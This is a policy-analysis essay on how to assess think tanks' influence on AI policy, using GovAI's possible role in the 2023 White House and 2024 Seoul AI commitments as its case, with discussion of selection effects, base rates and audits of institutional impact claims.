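Most of the public evidence of GovAI's access comes from its own annual report for 2023, and that evidence is strongest for Britain. GovAI says it produced memos for British policymakers and supplied the technology department with "implementation capacity through secondments". It also spoke at the first AI Safety Summit.

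The memos could be important evidence of GovAI's influence on the Seoul commitments. An assessor should find out when GovAI sent each one, who received it, and whether any of them discussed thresholds for severe risks. For each secondment, the assessor should establish the dates, the team and the documents the person worked on, because "implementation capacity" might mean drafting policy or organizing a summit. A secondee belongs to both organizations, so the assessor should not treat that person's recollections as an official's independent confirmation of GovAI's account. Without the secondee, the department might also have found someone else with similar views to do the same work.

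The evidence of influence on the White House commitments is weaker. In its annual report, GovAI says it shared the survey results widely with policymakers in the EU and the UK, but it doesn't mention American policymakers. This counts somewhat against the claim that the survey's authors emailed it to a White House drafter, although an annual report would not list every message. GovAI did have other American contacts. In early 2023 it ran an eight-week pilot course for current and future US policy practitioners. Before the July announcement, it also responded to two government consultations, one run by the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy. Interviews could show whether anyone who took the course or read the responses worked on the commitments.

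Staff moves opened further routes for influence. A member of GovAI's founding team joined Anthropic in early 2023 as chief of staff to its president, several months before Anthropic made the White House commitments. Jade Leung, formerly of GovAI and OpenAI, joined the AI Safety Institute in October 2023, before the Seoul summit. A staff move can only help explain decisions made after it. Rich recounts that Brookings helped to design the Congressional Budget Office, and that one of its economists, Alice Rivlin, became the office's first director. Her appointment can't explain the decision to create the office, which came first.

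Access is a hoop test only for a route that requires it. The claim that GovAI e-mailed the survey to a drafter fails if complete records show no contact between them. But the drafter could have found the survey online, or heard its argument from a company employee who had never mentioned GovAI. Suppose an assessor starts with these probabilities, and then a thorough search finds no contact between GovAI and the drafters:

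| Possibility | Before the search | Chance of finding no contact | After the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI influenced the drafters directly | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| It influenced them through company staff | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| The drafters read its published work | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| It had no influence | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.61 |

The search nearly rules out the direct route, but the probability that GovAI had some influence falls only from 0.50 to 0.39. To test the second route, the assessor would have to search the companies' records.

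## Correcting for selection effects

An assessor usually investigates a clause because it resembles something an institute recommended. This favours the institute, since a recommendation that was never adopted leaves no clause to investigate. Complete e-mail records and honest interviews can't correct for this kind of selection effect, because it comes from the assessor's choice of cases, proposals and witnesses.

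### How selection can look like influence

The simplest mistake is to study only the recommendations that succeeded. Suppose companies adopted five of an institute's 20 recommendations. A report on those five would make the institute look influential. But if the companies also adopted 20 of the 80 recommendations that other organizations made, the success rate was 25% in both groups, with no sign that the institute did better than the others. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) criticizes much research on lobbying for relying on captivating but unrepresentative examples. Political scientists often choose issues that are well publicized or have reached the last stages of policymaking, which most issues never do.

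Research also follows the political agenda. When a government takes up a subject, institutes write about it, and some of what they recommend will match what the government was going to do anyway. Siar distinguishes politics shaping research from research shaping politics, and gives commissioned studies with a political purpose as an example of the former. Checking that the research came before the decision doesn't fully solve this problem, because a well-informed institute can anticipate a decision and publish first.

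Governments tend to consult people who already agree with them. A post on On Think Tanks argues that policymakers' trust in a think tank depends largely on their backgrounds and networks, and on whether its ideas fit what they already believe. If officials who favour outside testing invite institutes that favour it too, the invited institutes will succeed more often than the uninvited ones even if the meetings change nobody's mind. Some officials also campaign for policies themselves, and about 40% of the advocates that Baumgartner and colleagues identified in Washington worked for the government.

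Funders can produce the same pattern by supporting work on policies that are already likely to be adopted. A foundation that paid for work on red-teaming in June 2023, after the White House had announced its public exercise, was likely to see red-teaming in the July commitments whatever its grantee did. Evaluators can check for this by tracking the applicants that the foundation narrowly rejected. If their recommendations were adopted as often as the grantees', the grants probably made little difference, unless the rejected applicants found money elsewhere.

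Finally, witnesses remember successes, and people whose proposals failed may have left the field. On Think Tanks' *Think tanks and impact* (2025) reports that 70% of the think tanks in a global survey claimed direct policy influence. Even if all those claims were correct, individual projects could rarely have influence. An institute with 20 independent projects, each with a 6% chance of influencing policy, has a 71% chance of at least one success. The same article describes a minister who enthusiastically endorsed a Jamaican think tank's report but carried out none of its recommendations in the next seven years. An interviewer who visited in the first month would probably have recorded a success. These selection effects can occur without deliberate overstatement, which is a separate problem.

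### One match from fifty recommendations

An organization that makes enough recommendations will almost certainly see one adopted. Suppose it endorses 50 practices, and each has a 5% chance of appearing in a commitment for reasons that have nothing to do with the organization. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one match is:

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.92

The claim to be tested is that the organization's work put at least one of its recommendations into the commitment. If the claim is true, there must be a match, so the sensitivity is 1. The false-positive rate is 0.92, so the likelihood ratio of "our recommendation was adopted" is only 1.08. The table shows how the ratio depends on the length of the list, and how far a match would raise an assessor's confidence in the claim from 0.5.

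| Recommendations | Chance of an unrelated match | Likelihood ratio | Confidence after a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 23% | 4.4 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 40% | 2.5 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 64% | 1.6 | 0.61 |
| 50 | 92% | 1.08 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 99% | 1.01 | 0.50 |

If a press release mentions only the successful recommendation, readers may use the top row when they should use the fifth. The assessor therefore needs to know how many recommendations the organization made, including those in its other papers.

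The number of matches is more informative than whether there is a match at all. If each of 50 practices has a 5% chance of matching by coincidence, the organization should expect two or three coincidental matches. It would get five or more about 10% of the time, and eight or more only 0.3% of the time.

However, these figures assume that companies adopt each practice independently of the others, which is unrealistic. If the practices came in ten groups of five that companies always adopted or rejected together, the chance of at least one match would fall from 92% to 40%, but any match would come with four others. The practices are also unlikely to have equal chances of a match. If five had a 50% chance each and the other 45 had none, the average would still be 5%, but the chance of at least one match would be 97%.

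### GovAI's list of practices

GovAI's May 2023 survey, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), contained 50 statements about what AI companies should do. Fifty-one of the 92 invited experts responded. A majority of respondents agreed with every statement but one. Respondents also suggested 50 more practices, so anyone who searched both lists for matches would have 100 to choose from.

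Several of the survey's statements resemble White House provisions. They recommend external red teams, sharing security information within the industry, protection against espionage, and bounties for reporting vulnerabilities. A statement about publishing the results of risk assessments partly matches the provision on public reporting. The list has no obvious counterpart to the provisions on watermarking or on using AI to tackle large social problems.

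These matches are weak evidence of influence because of how GovAI compiled the list. The researchers drew the statements from companies' current or planned practices, published proposals and conversations with experts. They were looking for practices that already had broad support, and 25 of the 51 respondents worked at AI companies. On average, company staff agreed with the statements more strongly than academics or people from civil society. This is a sensible way to identify best practices, but it also selects practices that companies are likely to accept. The paper's subject was also already on the American agenda, since the chief executives visited the White House on 4 May, while the survey was still open, and the paper mentions the visit.

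Schuett and colleagues noted at the time which practices were already in use. Red teaming was common at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and OpenAI had recently announced a bounty programme. The White House commitments include both practices. The researchers found no public sign that the companies had a chief risk officer, a board risk committee or an internal audit team, and the commitments include none of these. With so few examples, this pattern could be a coincidence, but it would be expected if companies had mostly promised what at least one of them was already doing. For practices that a company already used, 5% is far too low an estimate of the chance of adoption without GovAI.

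Schuett and colleagues suspected that agreement was so high partly because the statements were abstract. Abstract statements are also easier to match with a provision.

### Preference attainment and luck

Preference attainment measures how close an outcome is to what an actor wanted. On a scale from 0 (no outside testing) to 100 (independent audits before every release), an institute might want 80 and a company 30. If the final pledge is worth 60, the institute is 20 points away and scores 80 (100 − 20), while the company is 30 points away and scores 70 (100 − 30). In *Assessing Business Advantage in Washington Lobbying*, Hojnacki, Marchetti and colleagues (2015) similarly examined whether businesses and other advocates got what they wanted on 98 policy issues.

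A high score doesn't show that the institute changed anything, since the pledge might have been worth 60 without it. The political philosopher Brian Barry distinguished power from luck in an article on whether it is better to be powerful or lucky. According to Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, Barry defined luck as "the probability of getting what you want without trying" and decisiveness as the increase in that probability if you do try, so the chance of success is the sum of the two. An actor has more power the more opposition it can overcome. By this definition, if Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier but not more powerful.

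Suppose companies had a 70% chance of promising outside red-teaming without GovAI's survey and an 80% chance with it. GovAI's luck is then 0.7 and its decisiveness is 0.1. If companies then make the promise, the probability that the survey made the difference is 0.1 ÷ 0.8, or about 13%, assuming the survey could only help. For a recommendation that companies disliked, the chances might be 5% without the survey and 15% with it. Decisiveness is still 0.1, but the probability that the survey made the difference is 0.1 ÷ 0.15, or about 67%. Adopted recommendations that companies or officials first resisted are therefore the best ones to investigate.

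Nobody can observe how likely an actor in a real negotiation was to take an action both with and without a proposal, but a simulation can estimate both chances for artificial actors. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) replayed 121 cases in which a language model playing a policy actor had accepted a proposal, each from its original starting point. The model took the proposed action in 36% of replays with the original pitch and in 6% with no proposal. It did so in 41% when the prompt only named the action as an option, so the argument for the proposal added nothing detectable. The replays also show a selection effect, because every proposal had succeeded the first time and only about a third did so again. Real officials may respond differently, but if naming an option is what matters, any organization that named it could have had the same effect.

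An institute can also raise its score by asking for less. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (van Elteren and Kleshnina, 2026) presents a mathematical model of decisions that any member can veto. A proposer can moderate its demand until the least willing member lets it pass, and the record then shows only that the proposal passed. Each company could likewise refuse to sign the AI commitments. An institute that trimmed its recommendations to what the companies would accept could get everything it asked for, so the assessor should also score the outcome against the institute's earlier publications.

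Barry's distinction works less well over longer periods. The political theorist Keith Dowding extended it to "systematic luck", which groups have when the structure of society gives them what they want without their having to act. His main example is capitalists, whose interests governments protect for electoral reasons. Lukes and Haglund object that capitalists constrain politicians simply by doing business, and that earlier political choices gave them this position. Calling it luck leaves those choices unexplained. Similarly, GovAI may have been lucky in July 2023 because company staff already agreed with it, but some of them may have agreed because of GovAI's earlier work. An assessor who treats that agreement as luck could miss conceptual influence, so a finding of luck should always state the period it covers.

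### Following proposals forward

The best way to avoid studying only successes is to start with a full list of proposals and find out what happened to each. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) did this for 73 randomized trials that American city departments ran with a behavioural research organization between 2015 and 2019. Each trial tested a change to a letter, e-mail or similar message, such as a simpler notice to people who owed traffic fines. The researchers contacted every department and asked whether it had since used any of the tested versions.

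The departments had adopted a tested version in 20 of the 73 cases, or 27%. This seems low, given that the changes were cheap and the departments had helped to design them. The trial results mattered surprisingly little. Departments adopted 30% of the versions with a statistically significant benefit and 25% of those with no benefit or a negative effect. If these rates are taken at face value, good results account for only about a sixth of the adoptions of beneficial versions. But the difference was not statistically significant, and a sample of 73 is too small to rule out a larger difference.

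Whether the department was already sending the message mattered far more. Departments adopted 67% of changes to existing messages but only 12% of new messages. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to organizational inertia, since a department that already sends a letter only has to change the words.

van Elteren and Kleshnina found a similar gap in the records of the Antarctic Treaty, whose members decide by consensus. They compared 366 proposals and found that 80% of those revising existing arrangements led to an adopted instrument at the meeting where members submitted them, compared with 38% of those for new arrangements. In both settings, a proposal to extend something that already existed had a good chance of success.

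Proposals are harder to follow when no complete list of them exists. To deal with this, Baumgartner and colleagues drew organizations at random from lobbying disclosure reports, giving more weight to the most active, and asked a lobbyist at each for the last federal issue they had dealt with. They followed the resulting 98 issues for four years. Policy did not change at all on about six in ten. Support from organizations on a magazine's list of the most powerful lobbies did not predict success, which is another reason to be cautious about judging influence by reputation. Wanting to keep existing policy was one of the best predictors of success, so an institute that defends current policy can build an impressive record without much effort.

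An assessor of AI research could draw recommendations at random from an institute's papers, then ask each researcher for the last recommendation they made to an official. The main gap in this sample would be private memos. If the institute discloses only the memos that succeeded, the sample will again be biased toward successes.

### Comparing similar proposals

A full list also lets the assessor compare recommendations that an institute promoted with similar ones that it didn't. In this hypothetical example, the figures show how many practices the companies adopted:

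| | Institute promoted it | Institute did not |
|---|---|---|
| Companies already did it | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| New to the companies | 1 of 10 | 4 of 40 |
| Total | 7 of 20 (35%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |

Within each row, promotion made no difference. It appears to help in the totals only because the institute promoted a larger proportion of the practices that companies already followed.

The assessor should also match proposals on prominence, such as how many organizations had made them and how much press coverage they had received before the negotiation. This prominence has to predate the institute's campaign, because if the institute made a proposal prominent, comparing it only with equally prominent proposals would remove part of the influence the assessor is trying to measure. With only eight White House provisions, the assessor will also be able to detect only a very large effect.

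### Setting priors from base rates

Studies that follow proposals forward in time provide base rates for setting a prior. Some of the rates below come from studies by other researchers that DellaVigna and colleagues summarize, and the parliamentary figures come from the Nuffield Foundation's *The impact of house of commons select committees*.

| Proposals followed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| New messages in American city trials | 12% |
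| Development trials with US aid grants, scaled up to over a million people | 24% |
| Significant policy changes sought by British parliamentary committees | about 33% |
| New Antarctic arrangements | 38% |
| All recommendations by those committees | about 40% |
| Regional policy experiments in China, later extended nationally | 54% |
| Changes to existing messages in American city trials | 67% |
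| Revisions of Antarctic arrangements | 80% |

The range is wide, so the choice of comparison matters a lot. The eight White House provisions that the Seoul preamble repeated are more like revisions, while the promise to set risk thresholds is closer to a new arrangement. None of these cases is very similar to a pledge by AI companies, so an assessor should try several rates.

An institute's success rate also overstates its influence, because some of the proposals it backs would have succeeded anyway. Suppose comparable proposals succeed 30% of the time without the institute's backing and 36% of the time with it. If backing never causes a proposal to fail, it made the difference in 6 of every 36 successes, or 17%. For a proposal that has succeeded, the assessor can use 17% as the prior probability that backing made the difference. This prior already accounts for the proposal's adoption, so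 using the adoption as further evidence of influence would count it twice.

### Registering predictions

An institute can deal with several of these problems by depositing a dated list of its recommendations before a negotiation ends. The list should include the provisions the institute is trying to change and an estimate of how likely each change would be without its work. The institute then can't later omit its failures or claim that it had wanted the final text all along.

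Outsiders should make forecasts too, since the institute may underestimate its luck. *Predicting adoption of nudges in U.S. cities* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2022) collected forecasts for the city trials on a public platform. Forecasters predicted an average adoption rate of 32%, close to the actual 27%. But they expected the rate to be only 11 percentage points higher for existing messages than for new ones, when it was 55 points higher. Forecasters can therefore predict the overall rate well but badly misjudge which proposals will be adopted.

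Someone who gives a clause an 80% chance may already be counting on the institute's campaign, so the assessor should ask for one forecast with the campaign and another without it. When negotiations are confidential, the people who know the current draft usually can't publish a forecast. It is too late to register forecasts for the 2023 and 2024 commitments, but a dated message in which an official or company employee predicted whether a clause would survive could serve the same purpose.

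## Auditing an organization's own claims of impact

Selection effects can make an institute look influential even if its staff never exaggerate. But staff also choose which episodes to record and how to describe them, knowing who will read the account. A funder may renew a grant because of the account, while an official who feels upstaged by it may stop asking for advice. An auditor compares each claim with its original sources and identifies rival explanations the organization did not test.

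### Writing for funders and panels

*Whose Bright Idea Was That?* (Bressan and Hoxtell, 2023) examines how think tanks measure their impact, based on interviews with representatives of 16 of them, from the Brookings Institution to South Africa's Democracy Development Programme. Interviewees said much of the pressure to measure impact came from funders, who increasingly ask about "return on investment" and "value for money". Most of the think tanks counted what was easy to count, such as publications and media appearances. None had a measurement system that its representative found useful across the board, and only one had ever commissioned an external evaluation.

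One think tank that works to end violent conflicts asks staff to rate each publication or meeting by whether it gave a decision-maker new knowledge, changed an attitude or led to action. The organization acknowledges that the ratings are subjective, but they at least distinguish a minister who read a report from one who acted on it. Other think tanks write "impact stories" only after an apparent success, which leaves their failures unrecorded. Bressan and Hoxtell also report that some researchers claim influence just because they were in the room when a policymaker made a decision. Their study is too small to show how common this is, and both work at a think tank.

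Funders also shape what their grantees report. A post from the Hewlett Foundation advises think tanks to describe "the spaces you are being invited into", such as parliamentary hearings and closed consultations. The advice is reasonable for showing conceptual influence, but a grantee that follows it will report access whether or not the access changed anything.

British universities report their impact to the Research Excellence Framework (REF), a periodic national assessment of research whose results help to determine how the government divides about £2 billion a year. According to the University of Northampton's *REF2021 Research Impact*, impact beyond academia made up 25% of the 2021 result, and panels judged it on reach and significance. The rules included a counterfactual test, which required that the impact would not have occurred, or would have been significantly smaller, without the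 research. But the form allowed about 750 words to describe the impact and about ten sources to corroborate it, and it had no section for rival explanations. Universities also chose which cases to submit and whom to ask for testimonials.

Some funders also ask grant applicants for a statement of expected impact. These predictions are easier to inflate than claims about past impact, because nobody can check them yet. A REF case study names events and sources, so an outsider can check at least some of it.

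### Oxford's claim about Parliament

The University of Oxford submitted *AI*, a case study on AI alignment, policy and governance, for the 2021 assessment. The case study is a good document to practise on. It covers the Future of Humanity Institute, which then housed GovAI, and makes several kinds of claim.

One of Oxford's claims is that testimony by Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at the institute, "informed" a 2016 recommendation by the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that the government establish a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence. As evidence, Oxford cites paragraphs of the committee's report.

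Oxford dates the testimony to 24 March 2016, but the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) dates the hearing to 24 May. The inquiry had opened only on 22 March, according to *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), a page under the committee's present name, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. The wrong date doesn't make the claim false, but it is a reason to check the other details.

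The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's report *Robotics and artificial intelligence* quotes Cotton-Barratt on the difficulty of understanding an AI system's decisions and on privacy in healthcare. These quotations show that the committee listened to him and found him useful on those subjects, but they do not show that he gave it the idea of a commission.

The committee members may have got that idea from their own earlier work. In a previous report on big data, the committee had recommended a Council of Data Ethics, and the government had agreed to set one up within the Alan Turing Institute. According to Out-Law's *UK government urged to establish new Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, the committee wanted to base the new commission at the same institute. Oxford doesn't discuss whether the members were extending a proposal the government had already accepted.

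The University of Cambridge also claimed credit for the recommendation. *Artificial Intelligence governance, ethics, and foresight*, its case study for the same assessment, states that the committee agreed with a suggestion by the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price. Both universities cite paragraph 65 of the report. Both researchers could have contributed, but a panel member who read only one case study would not have learned about the other researcher. The two universities were also not entirely separate sources of advice, since the Oxford institute had submitted written evidence jointly with a Cambridge research centre and two other organizations.

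To test the claim, an assessor could read every written submission and transcript in date order to find out who first proposed a standing body. The committee's clerks might also remember when the proposal entered the draft report. If it was already in an outline before 24 May, Cotton-Barratt's oral testimony could at most have strengthened it.

Even if Oxford is right, a committee's recommendation is not government policy. Oxford headed this part of the case study "Changed policy regarding future of AI", but all three examples are recommendations by parliamentary committees or groups, and Oxford offers no evidence that the government carried any of them out. Cambridge connected its work to a body that the government did create, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. It quoted a named official, Cora Govett, who said that the Cambridge researcher Stephen Cave had helped her team "to establish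 the need for a new Government body", and it acknowledged that many organizations had lobbied for one. This is much better evidence, although Govett didn't say what her team would have done without Cave.

### Oxford's claim about OpenAI

Oxford also wrote that researchers at its institute "led by Miles Brundage" had contributed to a report led by OpenAI, and that OpenAI had said it would adopt several of the report's recommendations. Oxford cited the report and a statement on OpenAI's website as evidence.

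OpenAI's statement is weaker than Oxford's version of it. In *Improving verifiability*, OpenAI wrote that it "will be looking to adopt several of these mechanisms in the future", without saying which ones or when. Oxford cites no evidence that it later adopted any of them.

The description of Brundage is also misleading. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) gives an OpenAI e-mail address for him, and Oxford's staff table shows that he left the university in August 2018, 20 months before the report came out. So an OpenAI employee led a report that OpenAI then said it might follow. The obvious rival explanation is that the company recommended what it already intended to do.

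Other institutions could make the same claim as Oxford. The Partnership on AI's *PAI Researchers Co-author Multistakeholder Report on Improving Verifiability in AI Development* mentions co-authors from more than 26 institutions. Brundage and colleagues note that listed authors other than the primary ones do not necessarily endorse everything in the report. A better test would be to list the mechanisms OpenAI adopted after April 2020, exclude those it had already planned by then, and use earlier drafts to find out who proposed the rest.

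The report is also relevant to the White House commitments. Its ten mechanisms include red-teaming exercises, bounties for finding safety problems, and sharing information about incidents, which all resemble provisions that companies accepted three years later. Its co-authors included Jade Leung, Allan Dafoe and Markus Anderljung, who have all worked at GovAI. An assessor should add it to the timeline as an earlier source than GovAI's 2023 survey, but not credit it to GovAI alone.

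Cambridge claimed influence on another OpenAI document, the charter of April 2018, because the charter warns against competitive races and Cambridge's researchers had discussed that danger at a workshop with OpenAI in February. But Oxford's researchers had also warned about races, and OpenAI's staff could have been worried about them before the workshop. A draft of the charter from January 2018 would be enough to test the claim, because it would show whether the warning was already there.

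### A testimonial from a funder

Oxford's third claim is that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) helped make AI safety a focus of philanthropy. Oxford reports that Open Philanthropy had committed about $115 million to work on the risks of advanced AI since 2015. In an October 2020 e-mail, an unnamed Open Philanthropy programme officer called the institute an "invaluable pioneer and thought partner" and said that Bostrom's work had contributed directly to the funder's decisions.

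The e-mail is the weakest part of the evidence. Oxford presumably asked for it, and an author with doubts could have politely declined or left the doubts out. The case study also doesn't mention that Open Philanthropy had funded the institute. Praise for the institute was therefore partly praise for the funder's own judgement.

Two older documents are more persuasive because neither was written for Oxford's assessment. Open Philanthropy recommended the book in a report on AI risk in August 2015, and in September 2016 its chief executive named it as one reason for a change of mind about the subject. Suppose a funder would supply a favourable testimonial on request in 70% of cases where the research had mattered and in 35% of cases where it had not. The testimonial would have a likelihood ratio of 2 and raise confidence that the research mattered from 0.5 to 0.67. If the funder would have credited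 the research publicly, years earlier and without being asked, in 20% and 2% of those cases respectively, the ratio would be 10 and confidence would rise from 0.5 to 0.91.

This makes it the best supported of the three claims, at least as a claim of contribution. Oxford doesn't consider whether other people would have persuaded Open Philanthropy without the book. An assessor could request the funder's internal notes from before the book's publication and ask the decision-makers, without mentioning Bostrom, what changed their minds. If they were already leaning towards AI risk, the book might have affected only the timing or amount of the funding. The $115 million is the size of the whole programme, so it shouldn't be treated as the effect of one book.

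### Sorting GovAI's statements

An assessor can also sort an organization's statements by how much each one asserts. The table does this for GovAI's reports for 2023, 2024 (*Annual Report 2024*, 2025) and 2025. It gives examples from the director's notes and the sections on research, staff departures and policy work, and leaves out staff biographies.

| Category | What GovAI asserts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
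| Output | It produced something | More than 60 research outputs in the period of the 2023 report; three responses to requests for information from NIST in 2024 |
| Access | It reached or worked with decision-makers | Memos for British officials in 2023; feedback to companies on their safety frameworks in 2024 and 2025 |
| Citation | Somebody named its work | Expert testimony to Congress; the negotiations on the EU's AI Act |
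| Uptake | Somebody used its work | A GovAI report as the basis of a forthcoming OECD report; companies drawing on its research for their safety frameworks |
| Causation | Its work changed a decision or policy | Lennart Heim's research on computing hardware "has shaped AI policy in both the US and UK" |

Most of the statements are about output or access, including all the statements about policy in the 2025 report. Only one statement in the three years is clearly a claim of causation. It appears in a farewell to Heim, who was leaving for the RAND Corporation, and GovAI names no policy, document or date. To test the claim, an assessor would first have to choose a policy, such as the computing threshold in President Biden's October 2023 executive order, and then find out who had proposed it.

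GovAI wrote in its 2023 report that its research was helping to advance policymakers' understanding. This is a claim of conceptual influence, but it doesn't identify any policymakers. In its 2024 report, GovAI described its work as "directly informing policymaking processes across the UK, Europe, and the US", but "informing" could mean anything from submitting a comment to changing a rule.

An organization can also suggest influence without asserting it. In the 2023 report, GovAI described its papers on computing efficiency and on identity checks for customers of computing providers as covering "measures now being explored by the US government". It linked to a presidential order published in the Federal Register in January 2021, more than two years before GovAI's paper on identity checks. GovAI's sentence is accurate, but the order's date shows that the government had the idea first.

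GovAI says it gave some companies feedback on their safety frameworks in 2024, after they had promised at Seoul to write them. The feedback could have influenced how the companies kept that promise, but not their decision to make it. GovAI does not claim in these sections to have influenced the White House or Seoul commitments.

These categories rank what an organization claims, which may be less than it achieved. Anderljung's role as a vice-chair in drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI counts only as access, but a vice-chair can change the text directly, and an assessor could look for changes in the published drafts. The role may be stronger evidence of influence than the vague sentence about Heim. The categories can also rank a claim too highly. Oxford claims in its case study that its researchers' engagement contributed to policies at institutions including the Bank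 of England and the G30, a group of senior financiers and economists, but the evidence it lists for those two is a seminar and a talk by Bostrom.

Even output figures are worth checking. In the 2025 report, GovAI's director puts the number of people on its three-month fellowships at 74, but a later section gives 81. The two figures may cover slightly different groups. GovAI also reports that former fellows who answered its 2024 survey estimated, on average, that the fellowship had advanced their careers by a year and increased their impact by 50%. This is at least a counterfactual estimate, but the fellows were judging themselves and had reason to be grateful to GovAI.

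### Critics, officials and quiet advisers

People outside an organization can exaggerate its influence too. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through a non-profit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Its headline described a "billionaire-backed network of AI advisers" that had taken over Washington. Such reporting can uncover connections that an institute wouldn't advertise, and is good evidence of access. But evidence that a fellow's salary was funded doesn't show which clauses, if any, the fellow changed. Someone assessing influence on the July 2023 commitments would need to know whether any of the fellows had worked on them.

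A journalist warning about a funder's influence has a better story if that influence is extensive, and an institute raising money may also want to appear influential. When a critic and an institute agree that the institute was influential, the assessor should check whether the critic has independent evidence, because a critic who relies on the institute's publicity is not a second source.

Officials have a reason to claim authorship of an agreement and little to gain from explaining that someone else supplied the wording. The White House and the UK's AI Safety Institute each said they had "secured" the companies' commitments, without mentioning outside researchers. The companies also benefit if a pledge looks like their own initiative. An official text that does not credit a research institute is therefore only weak evidence that the institute had no influence.

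Some think tanks also avoid claiming impact because they fear being accused of advocacy or losing access to policymakers, according to the Hewlett Foundation. A minister may stop consulting an adviser who publicly takes credit for the minister's policy. American charities have a legal reason for caution too, because tax law limits how much they can lobby for legislation. GovAI's American entity is such a charity, and GovAI's 2024 report attributes the policy advice it lists to individual researchers, not to the organization.

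Confidentiality rules can also hide influence. GovAI held two of its 2025 events under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. An official who took an idea from such a meeting couldn't publicly credit the speaker.

An institute's silence about the commitments should still count as some evidence that it did not influence them. Suppose an institute that had influenced them would say so in its annual report 50% of the time, and one that had not would wrongly claim influence 10% of the time. Finding no claim would then lower confidence that the institute had influence from 0.5 to 0.36. For a discreet adviser, the figures might be 20% and 5%, and confidence would fall only to 0.46. GovAI publicizes its citations and meetings, so its silence about the commitments is probably stronger evidence than a discreet adviser's would be, but not enough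 to settle the question.

### Questions to put to a claim of impact

1. Who wrote the claim, and what did they stand to gain or lose?
2. Which decision changed, who made it, and did anyone carry it out?
3. Does the evidence show output, access, citation, uptake or causation, and does the claim go further than that?
4. Do the original sources support the organization's paraphrase and dates?
5. Did the researchers work for the organization at the time, and did the decision-maker help to write the research?
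6. Who else claims the same result?
7. Which of the evidence existed before anyone asked for proof of impact?
8. What would the organization accept as showing that it had made no difference?

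## Applying the methods to two provisions of the AI commitments

GovAI's survey may have helped put outside red-teaming into the White House commitments, and its work on risk thresholds may have shaped the Seoul clause on intolerable risks. The public evidence can't settle either claim, but it makes both look unlikely, and other influences look more likely. The tables below test whether GovAI contributed to each provision. The stricter question of whether each provision would have been missing without GovAI is answered separately.

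Every prior, sensitivity and false-positive rate in this section is the author's judgement. Someone who had seen the drafts would choose different numbers.

### The survey as a candidate cause

Schuett and colleagues ran the survey from 26 April to 8 May 2023. Respondents rated its 50 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that "AGI labs should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models" had an average rating of 1.8, and 98% of respondents agreed with it. "AGI labs" meant companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, along with Microsoft and Meta.

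A drafter who read the paper would have learned that experts favoured external red teams, but not who should run them or which dangers they should look for. The researchers also didn't ask respondents for their reasons. The survey was therefore more useful for reassuring officials that a pledge would be acceptable than for drafting one.

Six other practices also received 98% agreement, including third-party audits and restrictions on who can use a model. The July provisions include neither. Company practice explains better than the survey why the provisions include red-teaming but not third-party audits. Red-teaming was already common, but Schuett and colleagues found no sign of such audits at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic except a plan at OpenAI.

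The survey's ideas could have reached the companies through employees who took part. Of the 33 respondents who let GovAI name them, 11 worked at Google DeepMind and one at Anthropic. GovAI also invited the same experts to a workshop on 5 May, which 21 people attended.

The survey may also have reached the White House through Tantum Collins, another named respondent, who had worked on the national security team of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. In an interview, *Tantum Collins on what he’s learned as an AI policy insider* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), he said that the National Security Council had traditionally been closer to senior leaders' decisions than his own office. An assessor would need to ask him when he worked at that office and whether he passed the survey on to anyone.

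### Red-teaming before the survey

The three main rival explanations are all older than the published survey. The first is OpenAI's testing of GPT-4. In March 2023 the company published a system card, a report on the model's risks and how it had tested for them. According to the card, OpenAI recruited outside experts, including specialists in cybersecurity and biological risk, to attack the model. OpenAI also had the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, test whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources.

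The second rival is NIST's risk management framework. The White House text names it, so the drafters knew of it. But it appears in the second provision, on sharing information, as an example of a shared standard alongside "future standards related to red-teaming". The drafters apparently didn't think NIST had already settled how to red-team a model. The framework is therefore a weak candidate for the source of the first provision, though it may have made officials more comfortable with testing in general.

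The third explanation is the public red-teaming exercise that the White House announced on 4 May, four days before the survey closed. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Companies Commit to White House’s Call for Secure and Trusted AI* describes some of the July promises as developing "previous commitments around testing and red teaming". This explanation is compatible with the first, because a company that was already testing its models with outsiders had less to fear from a public exercise.

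GovAI had other chances to reach American officials when it responded to two federal requests for information, which JD Supra's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* mentions as background to the commitments. GovAI also reports that Ben Garfinkel and Markus Anderljung met policymakers in Washington, but it gives no date, so the meetings may have taken place after the commitments. An assessor should read both responses to see whether they recommended external red teams, and ask whom the two men met.

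### A White House official's account

The most useful published account of the negotiations comes from Ben Buchanan, who became the White House special adviser on AI in June 2023. A year later, he told the Washington AI Network (2024) that President Biden and Vice President Harris had brought the chief executives to the White House in May "to talk about the need for voluntary commitments". Officials "then worked with them on those commitments", and the companies returned in July with the result.

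This is strong evidence about timing. The White House was already seeking commitments on 4 May, before GovAI had finished collecting answers, so the survey's findings can't be why it sought them. Buchanan's account is less informative about content. He described the drafting as work between officials and companies, but didn't say who proposed which clause.

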